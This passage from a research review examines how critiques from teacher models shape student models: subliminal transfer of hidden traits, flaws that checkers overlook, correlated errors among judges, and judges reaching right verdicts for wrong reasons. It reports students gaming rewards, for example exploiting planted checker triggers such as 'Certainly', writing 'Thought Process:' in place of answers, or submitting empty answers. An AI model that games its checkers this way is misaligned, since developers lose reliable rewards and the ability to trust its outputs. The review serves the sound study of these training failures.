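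Training on revisions keeps the format of the critiques out of the student's answers, but the student still picks up the style of the revisions. On AIME 2024, the student trained on revisions wrote an average of 2,110 words of reasoning per problem, compared with 477 for the original model. It also solved more of the problems, so the longer reasoning may well have been useful. In the training data, only 5.7% of two-word sequences overlapped between the critiques and the revised answers, which suggests that the revisions rarely copied the critiques' phrases. Developers who use this method should therefore pay more attention to how the teacher phrases its revisions than to how it phrases its critiques.

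### Traits that the text does not show

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the best-known version, the researchers give the teacher a hidden instruction saying that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard every output that contains anything but numbers. A student trained on the rest names the owl as its favourite animal more often than it did before training.

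The effect depends mainly on a shared starting point. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theorem from the original work that if student and teacher start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher, whatever its content, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that the preference for owls doesn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) likewise reports much weaker transfer between different models.

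In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain how a student model can pick up a teacher's preference for owls by training on numbers the teacher wrote. A steering vector is a fixed set of values that, when added to a model's internal activity, shifts its behaviour in one direction. An instruction to love owls acts much like such a vector. It makes the teacher favour owls and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires a similar vector, and with it the preference for owls. In another model, the same numbers would correspond to a different vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the preference almost entirely failed to transfer.

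The effect can be fragile. The open-model experiments mostly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on instead of all the parameters. A number called the rank sets the add-on's size. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank in experiments with a teacher that loved wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 20.8% of its answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared when training could change all the parameters. It also largely disappeared when the student's general instructions in the test differed from those in training. At rank 32, removing the instructions from the test cut the wolf rate from 50.4% to 12.9%. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only under low-rank training. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so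 neither result explains the strong effects that Cloud and colleagues found in GPT-4.1.

A test for the teacher's own trait may miss what the student has learned. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training changed the probability of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. In 75% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make its student favour green, and one that preferred vermilion made its student favour red. If the same holds for character traits, a developer who suspects a teacher of flattery should also test the student for related habits.

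### Could critiques carry hidden traits?

None of these experiments trained a student on critiques, but three others come close. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) used ordinary prose. A teacher that preferred a particular animal paraphrased texts on other subjects, and strict filters removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. Training on the rest increased the student's preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference increased even when the paraphrased texts contradicted it. Critiques are also prose, and they leave the teacher more freedom than faithful paraphrases do, so training a student to produce them could plausibly pass on the teacher's traits in the same way.

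The other two experiments resemble the use of critiques as rewards, because the student trained only on its own writing. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a student write five lists of numbers for each prompt. A judge that favoured a certain animal marked one list as better and one as worse, and training on these marks shifted the student towards that animal. When the researchers swapped the marks, the student shifted away from it. However, they made the signal unusually clean by comparing the probability of each list under this judge and under a neutral one, then choosing the lists with the largest and smallest differences. An ordinary verdict would mix the preference for the animal with everything else that affects the judge's opinion.

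Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, left that mixture in. Their judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and the student trained on those scores by reinforcement learning. Of 48 combinations of model, animal and type of list, 17 showed a reliable shift towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small. A shift of 0.035 on their scale changes the relative likelihood of the two animals being compared by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge belonged to a different model family. They also report that judges favouring rude, harsh or persuasive answers passed on these preferences. Still, a probability for a whole text contains much more detail than a critique's score of 0, 0.5 or 1, so an ordinary verdict could transmit less of a trait.

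The risk that critiques pass hidden traits to a student depends on which model writes them. GPT-4o's critiques are unlikely to do so to a Qwen student, because the two models have different origins. When a model criticises its own answers, as in constitutional training, the teacher and student share every parameter, but an unmodified copy has no trait that the student lacks. The risk is greater when developers have fine-tuned or instructed a copy to act as a critic, because it shares the student's origins but differs from it in ways that perhaps nobody has fully examined.

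A simple experiment could directly test whether critiques pass a teacher's preferences to a student. A teacher that loves owls would write critiques of mathematics answers, with every mention of animals removed. One student, built from the same base model as the teacher, would train on these critiques, and a second would train on critiques from a neutral copy of the teacher. Any difference in how much the two students like owls would show that critiques can transmit this preference.

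If they can, filtering the text won't remove it, but comparing several training runs might. Egan and colleagues fine-tune one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher and look for a change that all the runs have in common. They estimate its direction as

$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

where Δ̄ is the average change in the parameters and *S* measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by the inverse of *S* plays down changes that differ from run to run, such as skill at a particular task, and leaves those that recur in every run. Exaggerating the resulting change makes the model mention the trait in unrelated conversations, and removing it suppresses the trait. This worked for animal preferences without anyone telling the method which animal to look for. Critiques would be a harder case, because they also share a format. The most consistent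 change across several critique corpora might just be the habit of writing critiques.

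## What happens to flaws the teacher fails to notice?

When a teacher overlooks a flaw, the critique contains no false claim for a reader to catch, and the student learns that the flawed answer is acceptable. A second model often overlooks the same flaw. In reinforcement learning, the student may learn to produce more of the flaws the teacher overlooks.

### Nothing to check

A reader can test a false flag such as "80 × 1.2 is 98" in seconds. When the teacher misses a flaw, it leaves only an approval, so the reader has to search the whole answer, which can take as long as solving the problem. The reader will usually find nothing. If 5% of approvals hide a miss, a reader has to check about 200 approved answers to find ten misses.

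Missed flaws probably also do more harm than false alarms when the critique serves as a reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) argues that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers in reinforcement learning, describes a supporting experiment in which Rad and colleagues trained a model to write code and deliberately corrupted its rewards. The model scored 20.8 with accurate rewards, 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs, and 14.6 when most were approvals of incorrect ones.

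Language models often make the more harmful error, approving wrong answers more readily than they reject right ones. In one test that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model approved 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Some models show the opposite pattern. In another test, AceMath-7B-RM, a scoring model for mathematics, approved 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

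### A student that approves almost everything

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to assess its own work as it solves mathematics problems. After each step, the model writes a short justification and a score of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. To make the training data, the researchers had the model write 10,000 solutions before this training, and GPT-5 wrote a critique of every step. They dropped solutions that were too long or badly formatted, and those where GPT-5's score for the final answer disagreed with a program's check against the correct answer. That left 5,056 examples.

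After supervised training on these examples, the student marked 4% of its final answers as incorrect, when 27% were. Two separate reinforcement learning runs then started from this model. One rewarded only right answers and correct formatting. The other also rewarded accurate critiques, meaning those where the student's score for its final answer matched whether the answer was correct. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

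| Training | Answers marked wrong | Answers actually wrong | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 4% | 27% | 11.4% | 98.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, no critique reward | 11% | 35% | 21.2% | 95.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with critique reward | 21% | 29% | 42.6% | 89.8% |

The figures for the supervised student cover only about 54% of its outputs. The rest had no readable final score, usually because they ran too long.

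One likely cause of the supervised student's leniency is that most steps in a solution are sound, so a student that imitates the critiques mostly practises writing approvals. Another is that the student was judging answers it had just written, and the reasoning that led it to a mistake would also make the mistake look right. GPT-5's wrong verdicts on final answers can't explain the leniency, because the researchers had already removed them.

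Reinforcement learning without the critique reward nearly doubled the share of wrong answers that the student caught, and adding the critique reward doubled it again. The critique reward also made the student reject more right answers. At the rates in the table, a student assessing 1,000 answers, 290 of them wrong, would catch 33 wrong answers and reject 9 right ones after supervised training alone. Those numbers would rise to 61 and 31 after reinforcement learning without the critique reward, and to 124 and 72 with it. With the critique reward, the student would still approve more than half of the wrong answers, and more than a third of its rejections would be mistaken.

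The reward depended only on the verdict on the final answer, but the student also became better at finding faulty steps. According to GPT-5-mini, it caught 57.3% of them, compared with 31.1% after supervised training. GPT-5-mini's judgments are only a rough guide to the number of flaws, since on one benchmark it marked 19.2% of the steps as wrong, while Claude Opus 4.7 marked 10.1%. Some of the errors the trained student still missed were elementary. In one solution, it approved the claim that 3 megaparsecs is 3,000 parsecs, when it is 3 million.

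This remedy works only if the developer knows the right answers, which is rare for questions about advice or conduct.

### A verifier that rejects everything

Yang and colleagues saw the opposite failure when they used reinforcement learning to train a verifier, a model that judges whether solutions are correct. About 75% of the solutions in the training data were wrong, and the verifier soon drifted towards calling every solution wrong.

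The reward explains why. Let π be the share of wrong answers in the data, *u* the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects, and *v* the share of right answers that it accepts. If each correct verdict earns 1, the average reward is

$$\pi u + (1-\pi)v$$

A verifier that is right 70% of the time on both right and wrong solutions earns a reward of 0.70, whatever the value of π. A verifier that rejects everything has *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, so it earns π, which was about 0.75 here. Rejecting everything therefore earned more than judging solutions with 70% accuracy. Yang and colleagues solved the problem by using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, which cuts the reward for rejecting everything to 0.50.

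An unbalanced corpus can produce the reverse problem if most of its answers are right, because the student can then score well by approving everything. Xu and colleagues' student could have earned an average reward of about 0.71 that way. At the rates in the table, it earned about 0.76 by judging the answers, so the incentive to look for flaws was small. A developer who watched only the average reward would barely notice the difference between a student that finds flaws and one that never reports any.

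### Checkers that overlook the same flaws

Developers often try to catch a teacher's misses by asking a second model to check the answer. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both overlook a flaw in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If they overlook exactly the same flaws, the figure is 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. In between, it depends on the correlation φ between their misses:

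$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \varphi\,m(1-m)$$

Here *m* is the share of flaws that each checker misses.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine language models that labelled 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and pairs ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. The table applies these values to two checkers that each miss 20% of flaws, assuming that their misses are as strongly correlated as the judges' errors were in general.

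| Correlation | Flaws that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.0% |
| 0.161 (least similar pair) | 6.6% |
| 0.391 (average pair) | 10.3% |
| 0.603 (most similar pair) | 13.6% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 20.0% |

With an average pair, the second checker halves the number of undetected flaws instead of cutting it to a fifth. Adding more models helps surprisingly little. A standard formula converts *k* correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

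$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent judges. An unlimited number with the same average correlation would be worth 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared errors, the judges reported a contradiction that wasn't there, so models can report the same nonexistent flaws as well as miss the same real ones.

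Agreement between checkers can be misleading because both may miss the same flaws. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain a flaw, and two checkers each accept every sound answer and miss 40 of the flawed ones. If their misses are independent, they disagree on about 64 answers, and about 8 flawed answers get past both. If they miss the same flaws, they never disagree, and 40 flawed answers get past both. A developer who sees only the verdicts might take the perfect agreement as a sign of quality.

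Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found similar overlap in a much larger set of models. For multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly, they counted how often the models chose the same wrong option. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. These figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

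Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when both were wrong, so a checker from a different developer should help somewhat. But more accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even after the researchers accounted for shared features. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated link. Replacing two mediocre checkers with two excellent ones should therefore reduce total errors, but the new pair may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

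Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. The grading model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers right whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A student graded this way can therefore lose reward for answering correctly where its teacher is wrong.

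A second model can also fail to check at all. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve a programming or logic problem and a copy of it criticise the solution, then asked a weaker model to judge whether the solution was right. In three of the five pairs of models they tested, the critic reduced the judge's approvals of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with letting the strong model argue for its own solution. In the other two, the critique made no difference. The critic in those pairs was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking of its own once it could read a critique. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critique, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

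The judges that benefited ended up about as accurate as their critics. They probably also learned to miss many of the same flaws, since the critics erred mostly by approving wrong answers rather than by inventing objections.

### When the student can exploit a miss

In reinforcement learning, a teacher's rare misses can become common because the student repeats whatever earns a high score. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the student can learn to trigger them.

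Random errors mostly slow learning down. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers that the checker approves and *b* the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − *b* and a wrong one earns *a*, so the advantage of being right is

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

With a perfect checker, *J* is 1. At 0, the student learns nothing, and below 0 it learns to give wrong answers. If Xu and colleagues' supervised student served as the checker, *J* would be only 0.10, because *a* is 0.886 and *b* is 0.012. If the checker were the student after training with the critique reward, *J* would be 0.32. A student trained with either checker would learn slowly, and would probably end with a lower score if training stopped after a fixed number of steps.

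This calculation no longer holds if the student can influence the errors. Suppose a checker accepts all right answers and usually misses 10% of wrong ones, but approves every answer that opens with a certain phrase. If the student uses the phrase in 1% of its answers, the checker misses 10.9% of wrong answers, which is hard to distinguish from 10% in an audit. A student that solves half of its problems gets an average reward of 0.55 without the phrase and 1 with it. Training therefore makes the phrase more common, and once every answer opens with it, the student has no incentive to be right.

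Egashira and colleagues, whose experiments Gupta and Joshi summarise, planted triggers like this in a checker for reasoning problems. When the checker approved any answer containing "python", the student ended up solving 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When it approved any answer that opened with "Certainly", the student's accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because the student gained too little from using it. The student also has to produce the trigger by chance before training can reinforce it.

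Students also find unplanned triggers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, a student learned to write "Thought Process:" instead of an answer in 94% of its outputs because the judge approved it. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, the student's performance collapsed in five of ten runs, usually because it had learned to submit empty answers.

Other systematic errors are harder to exploit. One set of programming tests let some wrong programs pass, which raised the student's training score by about 8 points but hardly changed its accuracy on separate problems. The number of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps, so the student evidently did not learn which mistakes would pass.

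An audit of the teacher done before training can become outdated even if the student never exploits the teacher's flaws. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without access to the correct answers rejected 68% of wrong solutions from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. This comparison did not involve training, but a student's mistakes may likewise become harder for its teacher to detect as the student improves.

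### How accurate does a judge have to be?

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with five judges. Citing their results, Gupta and Joshi report that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|
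| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% |
| math-verify, a rule-based program | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% |

The two most accurate judges produced clear gains. Yan and colleagues are more cautious than the review about the less accurate judges, writing only that weak judges may make the student worse. They tested no judge with accuracy between 81.1% and 92.0%, so the experiment can't show where in that range the results change or how suddenly.

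The judges also had an easier job than most teachers, because they saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the student's answer matched it. When Yan and colleagues withheld the correct answers from twelve language models, the best, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored 80.2%, and Qwen3-4B fell from 92.0% to 74.4%. Current models would do better, but a teacher's accuracy with an answer key is weak evidence of its accuracy without one.

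Accuracy on this benchmark is also a poor guide to how useful a judge is on a particular task. The program math-verify scored badly partly because half of the test was multiple-choice and text answers, on which it was right only slightly more often than chance. It scored 85.6% on numerical answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used the same program to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and the model improved when the answer keys were correct. The 81% figure therefore can't serve as a general minimum.

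### Is any error rate safe?

Zhu and Kang tested how the share of wrong answer keys in training affects a student model's accuracy. They first found that at least 16% of the keys were right in a dataset that other researchers had used as an example of entirely wrong keys. After removing those, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on different mixtures of right and wrong keys. The student's accuracy was 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong keys than with none, and 9.8 points lower with 100%. They conclude that no share of wrong keys is safe.

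The wrong keys were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own earlier mistakes, so they resemble the verdicts of a teacher that overlooks the same mistakes its student makes. The student matched these keys easily, earning an average reward 149% higher than with right keys, and it explored fewer alternatives. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, because training rewards the model for mistakes it already tends to make. When half of the keys were wrong, five variants of the training algorithm, some designed to cope with noise, did not recover the lost accuracy.

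Training on uncorrected human errors also made models less accurate. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi report that two other groups found students more tolerant of noise. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and their Qwen2.5-7B student still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with accurate rewards. Plesner and colleagues found that a student's best score stayed within 2 points of the score with accurate rewards when they reversed the rewards for up to 15% of questions. But tolerance varies by model. A Llama student in Lv and colleagues' experiments collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed.

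Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to the kind of noise, since Zhu and Kang's wrong keys favoured the student's own mistakes, while random reversals favour no particular mistake. Zhu and Kang similarly object that real checkers follow fixed rules and so repeat their errors. But the measured losses are closer than the conclusions suggest. With half of the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang's student lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500, about as much as Lv and colleagues' student lost with 40% of rewards reversed. The groups partly disagree about whether a loss of that size is acceptable.

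Nearly all of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a student, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Flaws that the criteria leave out

For open-ended tasks, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, trained a student on medical questions this way. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the student had not met rose from 39% to 65% during training.

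A stronger judge prevented that rise, but when other models compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The student had improved on the rubric's criteria but had apparently become worse in ways the rubric didn't cover. A more accurate judge can't prevent this, because it applies the same incomplete rubric.

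## Does a correct verdict mean a sound critique?

A correct verdict often doesn't mean the critique is sound. A yes-or-no verdict is easy to guess, and the model writing the critique can also reach the right one through a superficial cue such as formatting. Discarding critiques whose verdicts don't match known answers therefore removes some bad critiques but can leave many unfounded ones in the corpus.

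### Filtering by verdict

Verdict filtering keeps a critique only if its verdict matches a known answer or label. For a math problem, a program compares the final answer of the critiqued solution with the answer key and discards every critique whose verdict is wrong. The check takes almost no work because nobody has to read the critiques.

Suppose a teacher model writes sound critiques with correct verdicts for 60% of the answers it reviews. For the other 40%, its reasons are unfounded and its verdicts are right half the time, by chance. Its verdicts are then right 80% of the time (60% + 20%). The filter discards the 20% of critiques with wrong verdicts, but a quarter of those it keeps (20/80) are still unfounded. That is down from 40% before filtering, but because every remaining verdict matches the answer key, a developer could easily think that the remaining critiques are all sound.

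If the teacher understands a share *k* of the answers and guesses right with probability *g* on the rest, the unfounded share of the critiques that pass is

$$\frac{(1-k)\,g}{k+(1-k)\,g}$$

The table keeps *k* at 60% and varies what happens in the other cases.

| What the teacher does when it doesn't understand | Cases that pass the filter | Unfounded share of those |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses "right" or "wrong" at random | 80% | 25% |
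| Always says "wrong", when 75% of answers are wrong | 90% | 33% |
| Guesses at random, with up to four attempts | 97.5% | 38% |
| Copies the verdict from an answer key | 100% | 40% |
| Has to guess a number from 0 to 999 | 60.04% | 0.07% |

The second row's teacher gives more accurate verdicts than the first row's, but more of its surviving critiques are unfounded. In the third row, developers ask for another critique whenever one fails, which is common practice. Each new attempt is another chance for a guessed verdict to pass, so the filter removes very little.

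The last row shows why a correct answer to a mathematics problem is much better evidence of sound reasoning than a correct verdict. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Zongqi Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models rarely reached correct answers to MATH-500 problems through invalid reasoning, but often chose the better of two answers for bad reasons. A correct verdict on a mathematics answer is also weak evidence, because a model can guess "right" or "wrong" even when the answer itself is hard to guess.

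The filter at least discards few good critiques. Zongqi Wang and colleagues found that a wrong verdict almost always came with a flawed critique.

### Showing the teacher the answer

Yang and colleagues wanted critiques that explained errors, but didn't want to pay for a top commercial model. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems and saved the solutions it wrote during training. A teacher model, given a correct solution, then wrote a numbered analysis of each saved solution and ended it with a verdict of "True" or "False". They filtered the analyses by this verdict, which left 116,000 training examples for one verifier and 170,000 for a smaller one.

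A teacher that can see the correct solution can get the verdict right just by comparing two final answers. This is the fourth row of the table, where the filter removes nothing. The correct solution may also help the teacher see where an answer went wrong, which would raise *k*, but the filter can't detect this. As described earlier, people who read samples of these critiques judged only 77% to 80% of them right, although every verdict was correct.

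The finished verifier has to work without the correct solution, but it may have learned to state conclusions that its teacher got by looking at that solution. Yang and colleagues tested it by having a solver write 16 solutions per problem and weighting the vote among them by the verifier's scores. A simple majority vote was right on 61.8% of problems. Weighting by the verifier's scores raised this to 62.2% after training on the filtered critiques, and to 63.0% after further reinforcement learning. For the smaller pair of models, the figures were 55.7%, 55.5% and 58.2%. Training on the filtered critiques alone therefore barely changed the vote's accuracy, though it did prepare the models for the reinforcement learning, which Yang and colleagues say is difficult without it.

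### How often the reasons fail

HelpSteer3 is a dataset in which people compare two answers to a user's request and explain their choice. Zongqi Wang and colleagues had several models judge such pairs, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the models' critiques with the human ones. When a model chose the better answer, its critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained specially as a judge.

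In one example, a user asks about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge rates both answers factually correct and picks the first for its structure. The human reviewer also picked the first, but because the second contained historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI. A filter that checks only verdicts would keep this critique, since the judge and the human chose the same answer, and a student trained on it would learn to overlook those errors.

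*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same thing in more models. Gemini 3 Pro wrote reference reasons for each pair, using either the known verdict or several people's comments, and then judged whether each model's reasons matched the references. On HelpSteer3, the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons was 11.7% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, 44.8% for the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 59.0% for RRM-32B, a specialised judge. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest share, 5.6%, but it was compared with references it had written itself.

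RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B gave correct verdicts at nearly the same rate, 74.7% and 74.1%. But 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. Lai and colleagues then used each model as the judge in reinforcement learning. The student's reward rose steadily with both judges, but its results on separate tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

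The student never sees the judge's bad reason, but that reason can be a clue to what the judge will reward next. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the judge prefers the kinder of two replies because it has bullet points. The verdict is right this time. If the student then learns to write cold replies with bullet points, the same judge may prefer those too. Two judges can differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the unsound reasons caused the collapse.

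### Matching reasons one by one

The most detailed study of this problem is *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Binghai Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team measured what they call rationale consistency, which is how many of the reasons people gave for a choice also appear among the model's reasons.

The researchers took 250 comparisons from each of four parts of HelpSteer3: code, science and engineering, general conversation, and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the human comments on each comparison into single points. It kept concrete criticisms, merged duplicates, and dropped vague remarks such as "Response 2 is better" and statements that contradicted each other. The researchers read 93 of the lists and found them faithful to the original comments. They used only comparisons with three to seven points, with an average of 4.4.

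Each model under test had to list five reasons, the most important first, and then choose an answer. Another model scored how well each reason matched each human point, from 0 for no match or a vague one to 1 for a full match. Each reason could count towards only one human point, so a model couldn't earn credit for several points with one sweeping statement. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the score for human point *i* and model reason *j*, and π is a one-to-one pairing of points and reasons, then the consistency for one comparison is

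$$\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

where *n* is the number of human points. The final score is the average over all comparisons.

Binghai Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and even the best scored only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash differed in a similar way.

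One comparison shows how o3 and o3-mini differed. A user wanted advertisements for a product called "Tips", with the message that people should play their game in advance to relieve stress, and a "count limit 100". People preferred the second answer and made four points:

- The first answer never names the product.
- It uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement.
- It goes over 100 characters.
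- The second answer leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Both models chose the second answer. o3 counted characters, noticed the missing name and mentioned the missing idea, which earned it three of the four points. o3-mini praised the second answer for its emojis, clear labels and heading, which stated that the advertisements were under 100 characters. It relied on the heading instead of counting, and scored zero.

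The scores hardly changed when DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead of a weaker Qwen model. The ranking of models also stayed similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons that different people had annotated.

### Rewarding verdicts, reasons or both

Binghai Wang and colleagues then trained two Qwen3 models as judges by reinforcement learning. One version of each earned a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. For the other version, they multiplied that reward by a score for the reasons:

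$$R = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k\,m_k}_{\text{reasons}}\times\underbrace{v}_{\text{verdict}}$$

Here *m*ₖ is 1 if the model's *k*th reason matches a human point and 0 if it doesn't, *P*ₖ is the share of the first *k* reasons that match, and *v* is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose people made three points and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. If the verdict is right, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/3, or 0.56. If the fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the reward is (1/4 + 2/5)/3, or 0.22. So the model gets a higher reward for putting the important reasons first.

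The table gives the results in percent. RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a judge picks the better answer.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Reasons and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| RM-Bench, Qwen3-14B | – | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| RM-Bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | 84.9 | 87.1 |
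| JudgeBench, Qwen3-14B | – | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| JudgeBench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | 75.7 | 82.0 |

Training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, while a joint reward for verdicts and reasons cut that share to nearly zero. Both versions earned almost the same reward for their verdicts during training, so a developer who watched only that reward would have missed the difference. A reward for verdicts doesn't favor checking the evidence if an easier cue gives the right verdict about as often.

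Rewarding the reasons also improved verdicts on both benchmarks. Consistency, however, rose 12 points on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but only 1.4 points on creative writing. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the model started giving verdicts that contradicted them.

Lai and colleagues found a similar but less consistent pattern. On HelpSteer3, verdict-only training raised the share of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts that had unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%, but slightly lowered the share for Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 44.6%. Rewarding a correct verdict only when its reasons were also sound reduced the share to 29.2% for Qwen3-14B and 34.6% for Qwen3-8B.

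Both methods need reference reasons for every training example. *Judging the Justification* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't. It checks whether a judge's reasons are valid and support its verdict, then trains the judge to prefer the better of two justifications for the same correct verdict. The developers of DeepSeekMath-V2 also found that rewarding verdicts was not enough for proofs, and added a second assessment of whether the reported flaws exist.

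Binghai Wang and colleagues on the Qwen team use "deceptive alignment" to mean giving right labels for wrong reasons. In AI safety research, the phrase usually means that a model with its own goals behaves well in training so that developers won't change it, which is also called scheming. The team's experiments don't show scheming. A judge that has learned to favour emojis gives some right labels for wrong reasons without planning to deceive anyone.

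### Is a reason false if no human gave it?

A low consistency score doesn't prove that a critique is false. The score measures how many of the points made by human critics the model also found, so a model that lists five real flaws scores zero if the human critics wrote about different ones.

This happened in one of the paper's examples. A user wanted a list of moves for a character in a video game. The three human points were that the second answer called the game "streets of anger" instead of "streets of rage", formatted its list inconsistently and left out a section. The judge trained on verdicts alone scored zero, but two of its reasons were that the second answer misspelled the character's name and contained a language error, which are both true. These errors are minor compared with the missing section, but a student that learned them would not be learning anything false.

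In another example, the same judge again scored zero, this time after praising an answer for recommending a command option that, according to the human reviewers, does not exist. So a zero can mean that a critique is trivial or that it is false, and the difference matters a lot for a critique corpus.

The human points can also be debatable. In the advertisement example, "count limit 100" might have meant 100 words. The first answer's four advertisements total about 65 words, so they would have met that limit. A judge that read the request this way would lose credit for a defensible view. Human reviewers also overlook real flaws, as the CriticGPT experiments showed.

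The score can also be too high. A model that finds all three human points and invents two more flaws still gets full marks, because the test doesn't check the extra reasons. The training reward penalizes unmatched reasons that come before a matching one, but not those that come after the last match. Binghai Wang and colleagues also don't report how well one person's reasons match another's. A score of 0.4 would be quite good if two careful people agreed on only half of their points.

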